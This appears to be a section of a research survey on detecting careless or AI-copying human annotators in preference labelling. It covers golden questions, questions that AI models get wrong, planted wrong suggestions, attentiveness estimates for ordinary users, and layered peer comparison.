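A *golden question* is one whose answer the requester already knows, mixed in with raters' ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) adapt this old technique to preference labels in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They argue that the questions should have clear answers, because getting a close call wrong doesn't show a lack of effort, and that they should look like the rest of the work.

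Liu, Cai and colleagues find such questions by running a reward model on the unlabelled pairs and keeping those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove any doubtful ones. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with people on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They recommend using from a few tens to about a hundred questions. They also extend the theory of bonuses from simple pass rates to a broad class of statistical tests, and find the same slow improvement as n grows.

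An experiment with 90 Prolific workers compared golden questions with the instructed kind common in surveys, such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, it compared the accuracy on ordinary pairs of workers who got every check right and workers who missed at least one. The gap was wider with the golden questions, so these were better at identifying careful workers. The experiment did not test whether they identify copiers.

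Trusted checks probably wouldn't work better, because the selection method picks pairs that an AI finds easy. A copier's chatbot will get most of them right, and may do better than a person. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though passing earned them a bonus. Two AI models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed it.

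Current practice relies heavily on easy checks. In every 30 posts, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three questions that told workers which answer to choose, and it excluded workers who failed two. Schroeder and colleagues gave each worker two test questions among 20 ordinary ones. For the New York excerpts, they chose questions that 13 or 14 of 15 earlier workers had answered the same way. Of the measures against AI use that researchers reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, attention checks (61.3%) were almost as common as warnings (67.7%). These checks are still useful against people who don't read at all.

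### Questions that the AI gets wrong

To catch copiers, a requester needs pairs on which trusted people agree with each other but not with the AI. The table shows how different raters in the running example would do, where "right" means matching the majority preference. The last row uses an AI whose error consistency with the requester's AI is 0.4, and ignores variation between queries.

| Rater | Repeats own label | Right where the AI is right | Right where the AI is wrong |
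|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Careful, with unusual tastes | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copies the requester's AI | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Copies a different AI | 95% | 85% | 45% |

Random spot checks combine the last two columns, which hides most of the difference between careful raters and copiers. Even with a perfect answer key, a requester would have to check about 375 ordinary pairs for a careful rater to outscore a copier 95% of the time. Ten pairs are enough if the requester's AI gets all of them wrong. A careful rater gets at least five of those right 99% of the time, while someone who copies that AI almost never does.

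These questions also help when the copier uses a different AI, which is where conditioned CA failed. With ten questions, a careful rater would still outscore that copier more than 90% of the time. But a guesser gets half of them right and could easily pass, so the requester should also include some easy questions.

Finding the questions takes some work. Suppose three trusted evaluators read pairs until they have ten on which all three disagree with the AI, and drop a pair as soon as one of them agrees with the AI. In the running example, they would go through about 75 pairs and give about 115 labels, and the same ten questions could then be used to test every rater. If the AI instead matched the majority preference on 95% of pairs, they would need about 300 pairs and 390 labels. Nearly a quarter of the questions they found would also be faulty, because the AI had matched the majority preference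 and all three evaluators had missed it.

Real data may contain fewer such pairs than the example suggests. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), AI models agreed with people more on tasks where people agreed with each other. Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges differed from people's ratings mostly on close calls. If models mainly fail where people are also divided, clear cases of AI error will be rare. Fact-checking does have some: Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters were right on about six in ten of the difficult sentences that the AI got wrong. That is well above what a copier would score, but low enough that many honest raters would fail a short test.

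### Planting a wrong suggestion

A requester who supplies AI suggestions can deliberately suggest the worse answer in a pair where one is clearly better, instead of waiting for the AI to make a mistake. A rater who accepts every suggestion will accept the worse answer too.

Suppose careful raters reject 95% of planted errors, and the requester plants five and flags anyone who misses at least two. This would wrongly flag about 2% of careful raters. It would catch every rater who accepts all suggestions, and about 84% of those who accept half without reading them and check the rest carefully. Raters can also miss planted errors because they honestly trust the AI too much, so a first failure is a better reason for a warning than for dismissal.

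The planted error has to be one a careful person would notice. Beck and colleagues' participants missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules, so planting that kind would mostly test expertise. The requester also has to keep planted pairs out of the training data. Raters who discover the planted pairs may stop trusting good suggestions.

Planting false suggestions in the requester's assistant tests how raters use that assistant, but it doesn't detect raters who secretly consult their own AI. If the better answer is obvious, an outside chatbot will usually reject the false suggestion, and a rater who copies its answer will pass the check. Requesters can test for secret copying with questions that AI models get wrong.

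### Leaks and unfair failures

Golden questions lose their value once raters recognise them. If 40 raters all see the same ten golden questions while most ordinary pairs go to one or two people, raters can identify the golden questions by comparing notes. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite earlier research on such attacks as a reason not to use too few golden questions. If each rater got ten questions drawn at random from a pool of 100, two raters would share only one on average, but the requester would have to prepare ten times as many. Questions that depend on AI mistakes may also stop working when a new model is released, because it may answer them correctly.

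Raters with unusual tastes are still at a disadvantage. In the running example, a careful rater who matches the majority preference on 60% of pairs would fail a five-out-of-ten threshold about 17% of the time. Lowering the threshold to four reduces this to about 5%, but the share of copiers who use a different AI and still pass rises from about 50% to 73%. Questions about facts or instructions, where one answer plainly fails, would be fairer than questions of style. Asking raters to explain their choices after they fail would also let them defend an honest disagreement.

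### Filtering comparisons from ordinary users

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. These users have no contract, and because they write the prompts themselves, the company can't insert golden questions or ask them to judge a pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while users who click at random will choose it half the time.

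If attentive users choose the stronger model with probability μ, a user who pays attention to a share η of comparisons does so with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With μ at 0.74, for example, a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time has an estimated η of 0.5. After 50 comparisons, this estimate is typically off by about 0.29. That is too rough to judge one person, but the estimates may still improve a large dataset. The company has to know μ from elsewhere, because a fully attentive user with μ at 0.6 looks the same as a mostly inattentive one with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having staff label a few tens of samples to estimate μ.

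They tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and trained a model on the 80% who seemed most attentive. In the main tests, this filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't change the win rate, because attentive and random users were indistinguishable. A very large gap between the two answering models makes users easier to sort but can make the pairs less useful for training.

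The fully attentive user in these simulations was a reward model. A real user who copied an AI would therefore look very attentive, and a user who honestly preferred the weaker model's style would look careless. Copying is less of a worry with users than with paid raters, since users earn nothing by answering and can ignore the question. That could change if companies offered credits for attentive feedback, as Cai and Li suggest.

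### The case for comparing peers

Trusted evaluators are expensive. If a check takes as long as an ordinary label, checking a third of all pairs requires one evaluator for every three raters. Hidden questions cost much less because the requester can reuse them, but they cover only a few of each rater's labels. Peer comparisons can cover many more labels at ordinary wages, and the extra labels they produce are also useful for training.

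An evaluator's tastes can also distort the results. Suppose the trusted evaluator in the running example matches the majority preference on only 60% of pairs. A careful rater then agrees with the evaluator on 56% of pairs, and a copier on 55%. At $100 a point, the requester would have to check every pair to make careful work pay better than copying. The majority label of three careful peers would be a better standard, because the careful rater would agree with it on about 74% of pairs and the copier on about 70%.

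The most serious difficulty is that evaluators may use AI themselves. An evaluator who copies the same AI as the raters affects the raters' scores just as a copying peer would, so once more than one check in 11 comes from the AI, copying pays better than reading. Replacing evaluators with an AI because its labels agree with experts' would therefore defeat the purpose of trusted checks, even though *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that AI models agreed with the human annotators more than crowd workers did.

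A requester with a few reliable evaluators can use peer comparison to cover more raters. Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) that arranges raters in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, whose members then serve as the standard for the next layer, and so on down. The checks give raters in the top layer a reason to read, so the raters below them are compared with peers who read. If each person serves as the standard for four others, one evaluator can cover 84 raters through three layers.

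In theory, this removes the equilibrium in which everyone is lazy, as long as raters know which layer they are in. The requester still has to pay enough at every layer to make reading more worthwhile than copying. If a rater near the top starts to copy, everyone below has less incentive to read, so the requester should send the questions that AI models get wrong to the upper layers first.
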